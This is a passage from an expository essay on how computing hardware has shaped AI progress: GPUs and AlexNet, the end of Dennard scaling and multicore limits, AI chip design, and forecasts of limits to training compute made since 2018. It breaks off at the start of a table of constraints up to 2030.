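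The programmer had to manage the data carefully to get these gains. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but arithmetic accounted for only 0.5 percent of that, and the rest was spent moving numbers to and from the graphics card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent it examples in large batches.

Thompson and colleagues say that GPUs sped up deep learning by a factor of 5 to 15 at first and by more than 35 by 2012. But the 5-to-15 range is Raina and colleagues' result for sparse coding, a different method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks. The neural networks that Raina and colleagues tested mostly gained more. Another group reported a roughly hundredfold gain for convolutional networks in the same year. The benefit of GPUs depended on the method, the size of the network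 and the skill of the programmer, so no single figure describes it.

The extra speed let researchers stop scaling down their models and datasets. The deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues found in earlier papers had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights. According to *Building High-Level Features*, a 2012 paper from Google and Stanford, researchers usually reduced their models and datasets so that training would finish in a practical time, and typically used images of 32 by 32 pixels. Google's team used images of 200 by 200 pixels and spread the training across 1,000 ordinary machines for three days. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* described how to train a network of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. Large networks could be trained without GPUs, but GPUs made it affordable for a university.

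### AlexNet and the rival explanations

The breakthrough came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. A variant of the network won, with the correct label missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test photographs. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 percent. The basic version had an error rate of 17.0 percent on the 2010 competition's photographs and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 graphics cards.

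Each card had a peak speed of about 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. If training reached 30 percent of this, the total was

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A supercomputer of 1990, which Moravec put at a billion calculations a second, would have needed about 14 years to do this training. A typical AI computer of 1998 would have needed at least 28 years. An ordinary processor of 2012, 35 times slower than the graphics cards, would have taken about six months. That might have been bearable for one run, but Krizhevsky and colleagues had to train many networks to find out what worked.

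| Network | Year | Adjustable weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron | about 1960 | 512 | Motor-driven dials |
| Stanford's largest early machine | early 1960s | 1,000 | Memistors |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | about 60,000 | Ordinary processor |
| Raina and colleagues' largest network | 2009 | about 100 million | One GPU |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | Two GPUs |

The table is also evidence against a purely hardware-based explanation. In 2009 Raina and colleagues could already train a network with more weights than AlexNet, although AlexNet needed more arithmetic per example because it reused its weights across each image. They trained their network on unlabelled images, and it did not transform computer vision. AlexNet was also trained on ordinary consumer graphics cards, which rival teams could have bought in 2012.

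Labelled data became plentiful around the time GPUs became useful. Earlier collections had tens of thousands of labelled images, while ImageNet had more than 15 million. Nobody could have built ImageNet in 1990, because its creators gathered pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Even 1.2 million photographs were too few for a network of AlexNet's size, which tended to memorise its examples instead of learning general patterns. Krizhevsky and colleagues made more examples by cropping each photograph in different places and adding mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, though many of the new pictures were nearly identical. Without this step, they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off units at random during training.

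Another change made training faster. Older networks usually passed each unit's total through a curve that flattens at both ends, where learning becomes very slow. AlexNet's units output the total if it was positive and zero otherwise. In a test on a smaller network, units of this kind reached the same training error six times faster. The change needed no special hardware, so researchers could have used it in the 1990s.

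Krizhevsky and colleagues found that using two GPUs instead of one, with twice as many filters in each convolutional layer, cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. A technique that makes neighbouring units compete with each other cut it by the same amount. These gains are small beside the lead of nearly 11 points over the runner-up, but the tests don't show how much of that lead came from hardware, data or technique, or how AlexNet would have done with a tenth of the photographs or a tenth of the computing power.

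It may be impossible to divide the credit between data and hardware, because the arithmetic needed for training depends on the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples. A researcher who uses ten times as many examples, and needs ten times as many weights to learn from them, must do a hundred times as much arithmetic. In 1998, researchers could not have used most of ImageNet on the hardware they had, and they would have had very little data to train on even with two GTX 580s.

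Of the delays so far, this one most resembles a hardware-limited stall, because the method that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 was largely the one used to read cheques in the 1990s. But faster hardware would not have ended the delay much sooner unless somebody had also collected the training data.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker draws a stronger lesson from this history. An idea wins what Hooker calls the "hardware lottery" when it beats its rivals because it suits existing hardware and software, whatever its merits. Ordinary processors suited symbolic AI much better than neural networks, and Hooker calls the time between the invention of backpropagation and its success the "lost decades". That period ended when researchers began running neural networks on a chip designed for another purpose.

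*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues that brains and machines share certain principles of intelligence, and that successful methods adapt those principles to the hardware of the day. It therefore rejects the idea that existing hardware arbitrarily determines which methods succeed. But the hardware must still suit a method well enough to run it efficiently. Hooker could accept most of this, since neural networks had the right principles in 1990 but lacked suitable machines.

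Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, discusses a different objection, based on computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. This would mean that deep learning won on merit. But how well a method scales depends on the machine, and neural networks scaled badly on the processors of 1995 and well on the GPUs of 2012.

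The weakness of Hooker's argument is that few good ideas are known to have failed because of hardware. We can tell that hardware held back neural networks only because they later succeeded. If current hardware is holding back a better idea, nobody can identify it with confidence, and many ideas that run badly on GPUs would be no good on any other chip.

Hooker's candidates include capsule networks, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. Some of these networks' steps do not reduce to the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. Another candidate is sparsity, which means setting most of a network's weights to zero. In principle the computer could skip the multiplications by zero, but a GPU usually does them anyway.

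*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds the example of text diffusion, in which a model improves a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. It suggests that developers might neglect this method because chip-makers have tuned their hardware to transformers. This example is weaker because text diffusion models often use transformers themselves and work on many tokens at once, which GPUs do well, and because Google demonstrated such a model in 2025.

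A method that runs badly on GPUs has a serious handicap. If it runs 70 times slower than its rival, which is about the largest speedup that Raina and colleagues measured, and price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the method would need almost 11 years to reach the speed its rival has today. In practice it would take longer, because much of the improvement comes from circuits that the slower method cannot use.

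Researchers could find some methods like these by counting arithmetic operations instead of measuring running time. A sparse network that matches a normal one with a tenth of the arithmetic is promising even if it runs no faster on a GPU. Researchers would still undervalue a method in small trials if, like the transformer, it gains most at large scale.

Sales to video game players paid for the chips that neural networks needed. AI companies are now the main customers for the most powerful GPUs, and they want chips that run their existing models faster, so chips for a very different method would need another source of money. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, and recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also help create a market for it. Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020 went some way in this direction.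 It could skip multiplications by zero, but only if two of every four neighbouring weights were zero, so researchers who wanted the extra speed had to fit their networks to that pattern.

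## The end of rising processor speeds after 2004

Until about 2004, a researcher with a slow program could wait two years and buy a computer that ran it more than twice as fast. Since then, ordinary processors have improved only slowly at carrying out one instruction after another. This limit has the clearest physical cause of any hardware limit in the history of computing. It has affected neural networks much less because their arithmetic is easy to divide among many processors.

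### Dennard scaling and how leakage ended it

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what would happen if engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor and lowered its voltage by the same factor. The power that a switching circuit uses, all of which ends up as heat, is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Capacitance is the charge the circuit stores for each volt, and smaller circuits store less. Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks everything by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance and voltage both fall by 1.4, and the circuit can switch 1.4 times as fast, so its power changes by

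(1 ÷ 1.4) × (1 ÷ 1.4)² × 1.4 ≈ 1 ÷ 2

When transistors shrink enough to fit twice as many circuits in the same area, each circuit uses half the power, even while running 40 percent faster. The chip therefore gets no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

Chip-makers never followed the recipe exactly. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while chip-makers limited power use by switching to a more efficient type of circuit. After that, voltage fell in step with transistor size. But designers doubled clock rates with each generation, faster than the transistors themselves were speeding up, and the heat per unit of chip area grew 30-fold. By the early 2000s, they had little room left to increase cooling.

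Then the voltage stopped falling, for the following reasons:

1. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate rises above a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lowered the supply voltage had to lower the threshold too.
2. Some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get across. Each 0.1-volt cut in the threshold lets through about ten times as much current. The energy of these electrons depends on temperature, so it doesn't shrink with the transistor.
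3. At the 90-nanometre generation, which arrived around 2004, fast chips ran at 1 to 1.2 volts and leakage was already a significant part of their power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, concluded that lowering both voltages further would raise total power for the same speed.
4. If the voltage stays the same and everything else follows Dennard's rules, each circuit uses as much power as before. Twice as many circuits in the same area then produce twice the heat.

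A second leak came through the insulating layer under the gate. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this leak became significant once the layer was less than seven atoms thick. Chip-makers changed the insulating material in 2007, but that did not reduce the leakage between a transistor's terminals.

Lu (2017) reports in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law* that typical clock speeds rose from 6 MHz in 1982 to 3 GHz in 2005. That is a 500-fold increase, or about 31 percent a year. According to Sutter (2004) in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Intel reached 2 GHz in August 2001 and would have had a 10 GHz chip by early 2005 if the old trend had continued. Instead it was selling 3.4 GHz chips and had just abandoned its plans for 4 GHz. An Intel server chip from more than a decade later ran at 2.6 to 3.5 GHz.

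The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimated that single-processor performance grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004, and projected that it would grow only about twofold per decade after that.

### Several processors on one chip

Chip-makers were still getting more transistors with each generation, so they used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. If a designer lowers both the voltage and the clock rate of a core by a fifth, the formula for power gives 0.8³, or about half, of the original power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

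A second core speeds up a program only if the program has work for both cores. Most programs in 2004 were a single sequence of steps, so a second core did almost nothing for them. Sutter called the earlier period a "free lunch" because old programs ran faster on each new chip without any changes. Sutter and Larus (2005) warned that existing desktop programs might even run slightly slower on new chips, whose individual cores were simpler and had lower clock rates.

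Programmers had to find parts of their programs that could run at the same time, then make sure those parts did not change the same data in the wrong order. These mistakes are hard to find because they may appear only when two cores happen to reach the same step together. The National Research Council judged that rewriting existing programs to run in parallel was exceedingly difficult, and that nobody had yet found a good general method for writing parallel programs.

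Even a perfect programmer runs into Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a program's work can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ n]

For a program that is 95 percent parallel, on 64 processors, this gives

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 64) ≈ 15.4

The 5 percent that has to run in sequence takes up most of the remaining time. While it runs, 63 processors wait.

| Share of work that can run in parallel | Speedup with 4 processors | With 64 | With an unlimited number |
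|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 39 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 4.0 | 60 | 1,000 |

### Dark silicon and slower supercomputers

Adding cores also runs into the power limit. If the energy each transistor uses falls more slowly than the number of transistors rises, a chip can eventually hold more circuits than it can run at once. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

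Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how large this part would become. They used data on 152 real processors to find how much power and area a core of a given speed needs, then applied industry forecasts for five further generations of transistors. For each of a set of parallel test programs, they searched for the best arrangement of cores, including GPU-like ones. They projected that 21 percent of a chip would have to be off at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at 8 nanometres. By 2024 the programs would run 7.9 times as fast as in 2008, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled with every generation.

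Lu, who worked for an AI chip company, objected that the study had confused the physical limit with Amdahl's law and had dismissed parallelism too early. The objection has some merit, because the test programs did not include deep learning, which has far more work that can be done in parallel. But the power limit also applies to AI chips, and their designers have had to find ways to do more arithmetic per watt.

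Supercomputers also slowed down, although their programmers had been writing parallel software for decades. The TOP500 list ranks the 500 fastest machines that owners submit by how fast they solve a large set of equations. Space Daily's *Supercomputing progress slows* reports that the speed of the slowest machine on the list grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55 percent a year after that. Figures in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) show that it rose from 2.13 to 2.57 petaflop/s (thousand trillion FLOP per second) between June 2024 and November 2025, which is about 14 percent a year.

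Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines stayed fast for longer. According to Data Center Knowledge, it was about 80 percent a year until it slowed throughout the list after June 2013. The Next Platform (2019) reported that Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's compilers, blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. The delay makes sense, because a supercomputer centre can keep adding processors for as long as it can pay for them and supply the power. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new machines on the list, the fewest ever.

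This doesn't show that AI compute slowed down, because many AI companies don't submit their data centres to the list, and the test uses 64-bit numbers, which AI rarely needs. The combined speed of the computers on the list still grew by about 53 percent a year between June 2024 and November 2025, largely because of a few very large machines.

### Why neural networks escaped

The units in a layer of a neural network don't depend on one another's results, so a computer can calculate them at the same time. Together, their sums amount to multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications, which a million processors could in principle share, with each calculating one entry of the result. Every number in the tables is also used to calculate 1,000 entries, so the computer can reuse numbers it has already fetched and spend less time waiting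 for memory.

GPUs could therefore run neural networks very fast without high clock rates. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) compare Nvidia's P100 with the Intel server chip mentioned above. The P100 ran at only 1.1 GHz but did 3,584 calculations at once, against 28 for the Intel chip. Other programs gained less from GPUs. By Nvidia's own measurements, a plasma physics program ran only five times as fast.

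Google went further after a rough calculation in the early 2010s. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, recalls that running a new speech recogniser on ordinary processors would have required twice as many computers in Google's data centres. Google designed a chip for neural networks instead, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The first TPU had 65,536 small multipliers and could do 92 trillion operations a second. Counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, its clock rate was

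92 trillion ÷ (65,536 × 2) ≈ 0.7 GHz

Google's TPU ran at about a fifth of the clock speed of Intel's 2004 chips, yet it ran neural networks on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary processors of its day.

Amdahl's law still limits AI training to some extent. Each update to a network's weights has to wait for the previous one, and in a large training run thousands of chips must exchange results between updates. Developers can give the chips more examples to process per update, but beyond a certain point the extra examples improve the network very little.

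Without parallel arithmetic, AI would probably have stalled. Dean cites an estimate that the performance of general-purpose processors now doubles only every 20 years. At that rate, they would have become about 60 percent faster between 2012 and 2026. Hardware has sped up AI methods at roughly that rate if they depend on a long chain of steps, each needing the result of the last.

### Where the gains in AI chips came from

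AI chips have improved since then through shorter numbers, specialised circuits, smaller transistors and larger packages.

Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so designers can use numbers with fewer bits. Dean explains that the main part of a multiplier needs (M + 1)² small adding circuits, where M is the number of binary digits after the point. The table extends this rule to common 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

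| Number format | Digits after the point (M) | Adding circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 576 |
| Standard 16-bit | 10 | 121 |
| bfloat16, Google's 16-bit format | 7 | 64 |
| 8-bit | 3 | 16 |
| 4-bit | 1 | 4 |

Going from 32 bits to 4 makes this part of the multiplier 144 times smaller. The whole chip gains much less because it also has to store and move the numbers, and using an eighth as many bits reduces that work by at most a factor of eight. Developers also can't always use the shortest format without making the network less accurate. Going below 4 bits would add little further gain.

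Specialised circuits save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A fast general-purpose processor uses roughly 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to handle one instruction, while a 16-bit multiplication uses about 1.1 picojoules. If each instruction triggers one multiplication, arithmetic accounts for about 4 percent of this energy. If it triggers a thousand, as it can in a circuit built to multiply tables of numbers, the share rises to about 97 percent. This explains much of the first TPU's advantage in operations per watt, which Dean puts at 30 to 80 times. Designers can't repeat this saving because little of the energy now goes to handling instructions.

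Smaller transistors still help, but less than they used to. By 2018 Intel's processors had only about a fifteenth as many transistors as Moore's law had predicted, and the time between generations has been growing. The memory cells on a chip are also shrinking more slowly than its other circuits. On Google's second TPU, memory took up 44 percent of the chip, external connections 15 percent, and arithmetic and control 41 percent. If engineers halved the area of the arithmetic and control circuits alone, the chip would shrink by only about a fifth.

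Chip packages can keep growing for some time. Manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package and place stacked memory beside them. But a package with twice as much silicon costs about twice as much to make and uses about twice the power, so the buyer gets a faster chip but not necessarily more computing per dollar.

Google's TPUs show how much designers could gain without reducing numerical precision. From the second generation in 2017 to the seventh, each chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,300 trillion operations a second, while the speed at which it can fetch data from memory rose only about 12-fold. The largest group of connected TPUs also grew from 256 to 9,216 chips, which increased the group's total speed another 36-fold, but Google had to pay for the extra chips.

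### How much further silicon can go

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used two forecasts for the change from 45-nanometre to 8-nanometre transistors. The energy of each operation (capacitance times the square of the voltage) falls 32-fold in the industry's official roadmap but only sixfold in the more cautious forecast. The roadmap also predicted that clock rates would nearly quadruple, which did not happen.

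One remaining way to save energy is to run chips at a lower voltage. In measurements by Dennard and colleagues, energy per operation varied with the voltage to the power 2.5, so going from 1 volt to 0.6 would cut it by a factor of about 3.6. The transistors would be slower, but an AI chip can partly compensate by using more of them. Voltage can't keep falling for long, because the best threshold voltage rises as the supply voltage falls. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that the gap between the two shrinks from 0.82 volts with a 1-volt supply to 0.23 volts with a 0.55-volt supply, and a transistor with such a small gap is very slow.

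Transistors can also shrink only so far. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites a 2015 estimate that heat would start to switch silicon transistors on and off at random once their gates were 4 to 5 nanometres long. Constantin expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. The names of chip generations no longer match any length on the chip, so a "3-nanometre" chip has not passed this limit. Constantin also quotes a forecast that printing circuits with light would reach its own limit around 2029.

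Engineers could then stack transistors in layers. Constantin thought stacking and better packaging could raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. But a second layer does not reduce the energy each operation uses, and its heat has to escape through the same surface.

Better arithmetic circuits may not save much energy. Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes around 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, more than a thousand times as much as a 16-bit multiplication. Stacked memory cuts this to about a quarter, which is still hundreds of times the energy of the multiplication. If a chip uses each number only a few times, most of its energy will therefore go to moving data, however efficient its multipliers are.

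### Who pays for general-purpose chips

Thompson and Spanuth argue that specialised chips make the slowdown in general-purpose processors worse. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. When progress slows, customers keep their computers for longer, and those with the most demanding work move to specialised chips. The makers of general-purpose processors then have less money to develop the next generation, so progress slows further.

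Slower progress also makes specialised chips a better investment. Suppose one is ten times as fast as a general-purpose processor. If general-purpose chips kept improving in performance per dollar by 48 percent a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, they would catch up in about six years. At 10 percent a year, which is more than Thompson and Spanuth report for the years after 2008, they would take 24 years.

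They expected computing to split into a "fast lane" with specialised chips and a "slow lane" without them. Supercomputers have moved in this direction. Only a handful of the top 500 had specialised processors before 2010, but 277 had them in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). However, the fastest machine on that list, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflop/s (million trillion FLOP per second) using only general-purpose processors (TOP500, 2026).

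Both kinds of chip depend on the same factories and manufacturing methods, which weakens the argument. Thompson and Spanuth note that a cutting-edge factory cost $7 billion and that only three of the 25 companies making the most advanced chips in 2000 were still doing so. AI companies now help pay for new manufacturing methods that makers of ordinary processors can also use. But they do not pay to design better general-purpose cores, and a program that must run one step at a time gains little from the extra transistors these methods provide.

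## Forecasts since 2018 that growth in AI compute would end

Parallel chips let AI developers keep adding computing power after ordinary processors stalled, and since 2018 several analysts have estimated how long this could continue. Most estimated only a few more years. Enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with what developers have built and spent.

### The 3.4-month trend and what it would have cost

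OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in 2017. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it worked from the hardware and the training time, usually assuming a utilisation of a third. For AlexNet the two methods agreed to within 10 percent. Record training compute had grown 300,000-fold and was doubling every 3.4 months, which gives

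growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 11.5

The hardware for the largest training runs still cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for this. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Computing was becoming ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, which did little to offset a tenfold rise in compute every year. By Carey's figures, the cost of a record experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so

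years left = (1.1 to 1.4) × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ $10 million)

For a company, Carey set the limit at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. For the American government it was $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. The trend would reach the company limit in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in 5 to 6. Chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey gave the trend ten years at the very most. (Carey used 3.5 months, the doubling time in OpenAI's original text as AI Impacts quotes it, and made a slip in converting growth rates that lengthened each wait by a few months. Neither matters much in an estimate this rough.)

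Carey's limit held, and growth fell far short of Brockman's forecast. Five years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied record compute by about 200,000, but it grew only about 120-fold between AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and GPT-4 in 2023. Carey had also calculated that the trend would reach the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by a middling estimate, in three and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run was for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in 2025, seven years after Carey wrote.

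But the trend ended while training was still affordable. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. It probably cost around $5 million to train, thousands of times less than Carey's limit for a company. Carey had said that the figures were upper bounds and that growth could stop sooner.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) offered a better explanation in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, based on 123 systems. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other notable contemporary models. OpenAI had fitted a single trend to the small models before this jump and the large ones after it, so a one-time increase in budgets looked like very fast steady growth. Another analyst measured growth from the top of the jump and concluded in 2021 that it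 had almost stopped.

When Sevilla and colleagues separated the two groups, compute doubled about every six months for ordinary models and every ten months for the largest. The ten-month figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 8 to 17 months. It rests on 16 models, which the researchers picked by eye before finding a statistical rule that matched their choice. Growth since then has been closer to the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

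Annual growth in AI compute slowed from 11.5-fold to fivefold, if the earlier figure was accurate. Over five years, the higher rate would produce 64 times as much compute as the lower one, but fivefold growth is still far faster than chip improvement alone could provide.

OpenAI later added older systems to its analysis and found that compute for programs that learn had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with AI winters making little difference. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's history, in which the typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because doubling every two years over that period would mean a 33,000-fold increase. OpenAI's estimates for the older systems are accurate only to the nearest factor of ten, and they cover a few headline results rather than typical programs. They also count all the arithmetic in a training run, so a researcher with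 a slow computer could raise the total by leaving it on for weeks.

People often cited the 3.4-month trend as a reason to expect very capable AI soon. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* argued that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If the successes of 2012 to 2017 had needed a 300,000-fold increase in compute, equal successes afterwards might need another increase that large.

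### The compute needed to halve an error

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much compute each improvement takes. They began with a theoretical minimum:

1. Neural networks work best with more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow with the number of examples, n.
2. Training compute depends on weights multiplied by examples, so it grows at least as fast as n².
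3. Statistical theory says that error falls no faster than 1 ÷ √n, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples.

Halving the error therefore takes at least 4² = 16 times the compute. If performance means 1 divided by the error, compute grows as the fourth power of performance.

They then collected 1,058 papers on five tasks. For image recognition on ImageNet, compute had grown as roughly the ninth power of performance:

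compute to halve the error = 2⁹ = 512 times as much

That is 32 times the theoretical minimum. The statistical uncertainty is large. The exponent could plausibly be between 7 and 13.9, which means between 128 and about 15,000 times the compute. Computing power explained 43 percent of the variation in performance. Allowing for better algorithms over time explained another 12 percent, and three years of better algorithms improved performance about as much as ten times the compute.

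The ninth power comes from the arithmetic a network does in a single pass, which few papers on the other tasks reported. For those, Thompson and colleagues multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This cruder measure gave an exponent of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for answering questions, and around 50 for the remaining tasks, where researchers had used far more hardware for small gains. The paper projected what further progress would take:

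| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target error | Projected compute | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (recognising photographs) | 11.5% | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | $100 billion |
| MS COCO (finding objects in pictures) | 46.7% | 30% | 10³² FLOP | $10¹⁵ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions on a text) | 4.6% | 2% | 10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million |
| CoNLL 2003 (spotting names in text) | 6.5% | 2% | 10⁵² FLOP | $10³⁵ |
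| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 10³² FLOP | $10¹⁵ |

These projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and put the cost of the ImageNet target at $10¹⁹, a hundred million times higher. The projection in the table also appears to use the exponent of 14, because

(11.5 ÷ 5)⁹ ≈ 1,800, but (11.5 ÷ 5)¹⁴ ≈ 116,000

and the paper gives the increase as 100,000-fold. With the ninth power, a training run that cost $1 million in 2020 would have to cost about $2 billion, not $100 billion. Companies have since spent that kind of money on AI without hesitation.

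Nobody has tested these figures by experiment. Only the SQuAD figure in the table is smaller than the amount of compute used to train Grok 4, and developers used their compute to train general language models instead of trying to improve results on these benchmarks. On ImageNet, Google's CoCa model set a record in 2022 with an error of 9 percent, still well above the target. Some of ImageNet's labels are also wrong, which limits how low the error can go regardless of compute.

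Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They argued that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends", and that researchers would need much more efficient methods. That warning may well be right. They also concluded that computing limits would soon constrain deep learning in a range of applications, but they were wrong about the timing. Training compute for leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

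Most of the increase came from a source that the paper considered unattractive, which was running more machines for longer at ever higher cost. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and that price-performance has recently improved by a factor of 1.49. Together these give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the observed fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of it.

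Methods also changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. But reasoning models are still deep learning, and they use a great deal of compute for each answer, whereas Thompson and colleagues had expected scarcity to push researchers towards methods that needed less.

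### Budgets, chip supply and traffic between processors

In CSET's *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) returned to the 3.4-month doubling trend and estimated when rising costs would end it. They started from Google's rental prices, at which GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million to train. If the compute used in the largest training runs had followed the trend, one such run would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022. The cost would have matched that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and US GDP by June 2026.

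Cheaper chips hardly changed the last date. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, it moved only to May 2027. With such fast growth, a mistake in the starting figures has little effect:

change in date = 3.4 months × log₂(size of the error)

Lohn and Musser's estimate of chip supply was far too high. They thought that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, while Epoch AI later cited a report that Nvidia, by far the largest supplier, shipped 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022. With the higher figure, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The lower figure brings this date forward by only about a year, because a tenfold error moves it by just 11 months.

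They also worried about how hard it was to make many chips work together. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft, was spread over 280 GPUs, with its layers divided among 35 servers and each layer split across eight chips. The chips must constantly exchange results, and at large scale they can spend much of their time waiting. Lohn and Musser called this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further.

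Their forecast about the trend was correct. They expected it to break within two or three years if it had not already, and pointed out that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute needed to stay on the trend in 2020. Their estimate for GPT-4 was also surprisingly close. Assuming that it would be 100 times the size of GPT-3, they estimated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated about 2 × 10²⁵.

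Lohn and Musser were much less successful at predicting what would come next. They expected efficiency to matter more than scale, so they advised governments to prioritize training researchers over outspending rivals on computing power. Compute kept growing fivefold a year. The traffic problem also proved manageable. Megatron-Turing was trained on 4,480 GPUs in 2021. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on 16,000 GPUs, each more powerful than those used for Megatron-Turing, and Epoch AI researchers think xAI used about 80,000 for Grok 3.

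They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as physicists had spent on finding the Higgs boson, and that judgement still stands. Grok 4's training run would have cost about $800 million, assuming it reached 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak speed and each chip cost $2 an hour to rent. A company's total spending can be much higher. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate that would pass Carey's $20 billion limit for one experiment in about six months. Anthropic's figure, however, covers everything from experiments to serving customers.

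These dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting figures. If costs had risen 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3's $1.65 million, instead of following the 3.4-month doubling trend, a training run would not cost as much as American GDP until about 2033. Lohn and Musser's calculation was sound, but they extrapolated a trend that had probably ended by the time they published it.

### The case that growth could last until 2030

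In 2024 Epoch AI reached the opposite conclusion to these earlier forecasts. It asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and found that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. This would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
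|---|---|---|
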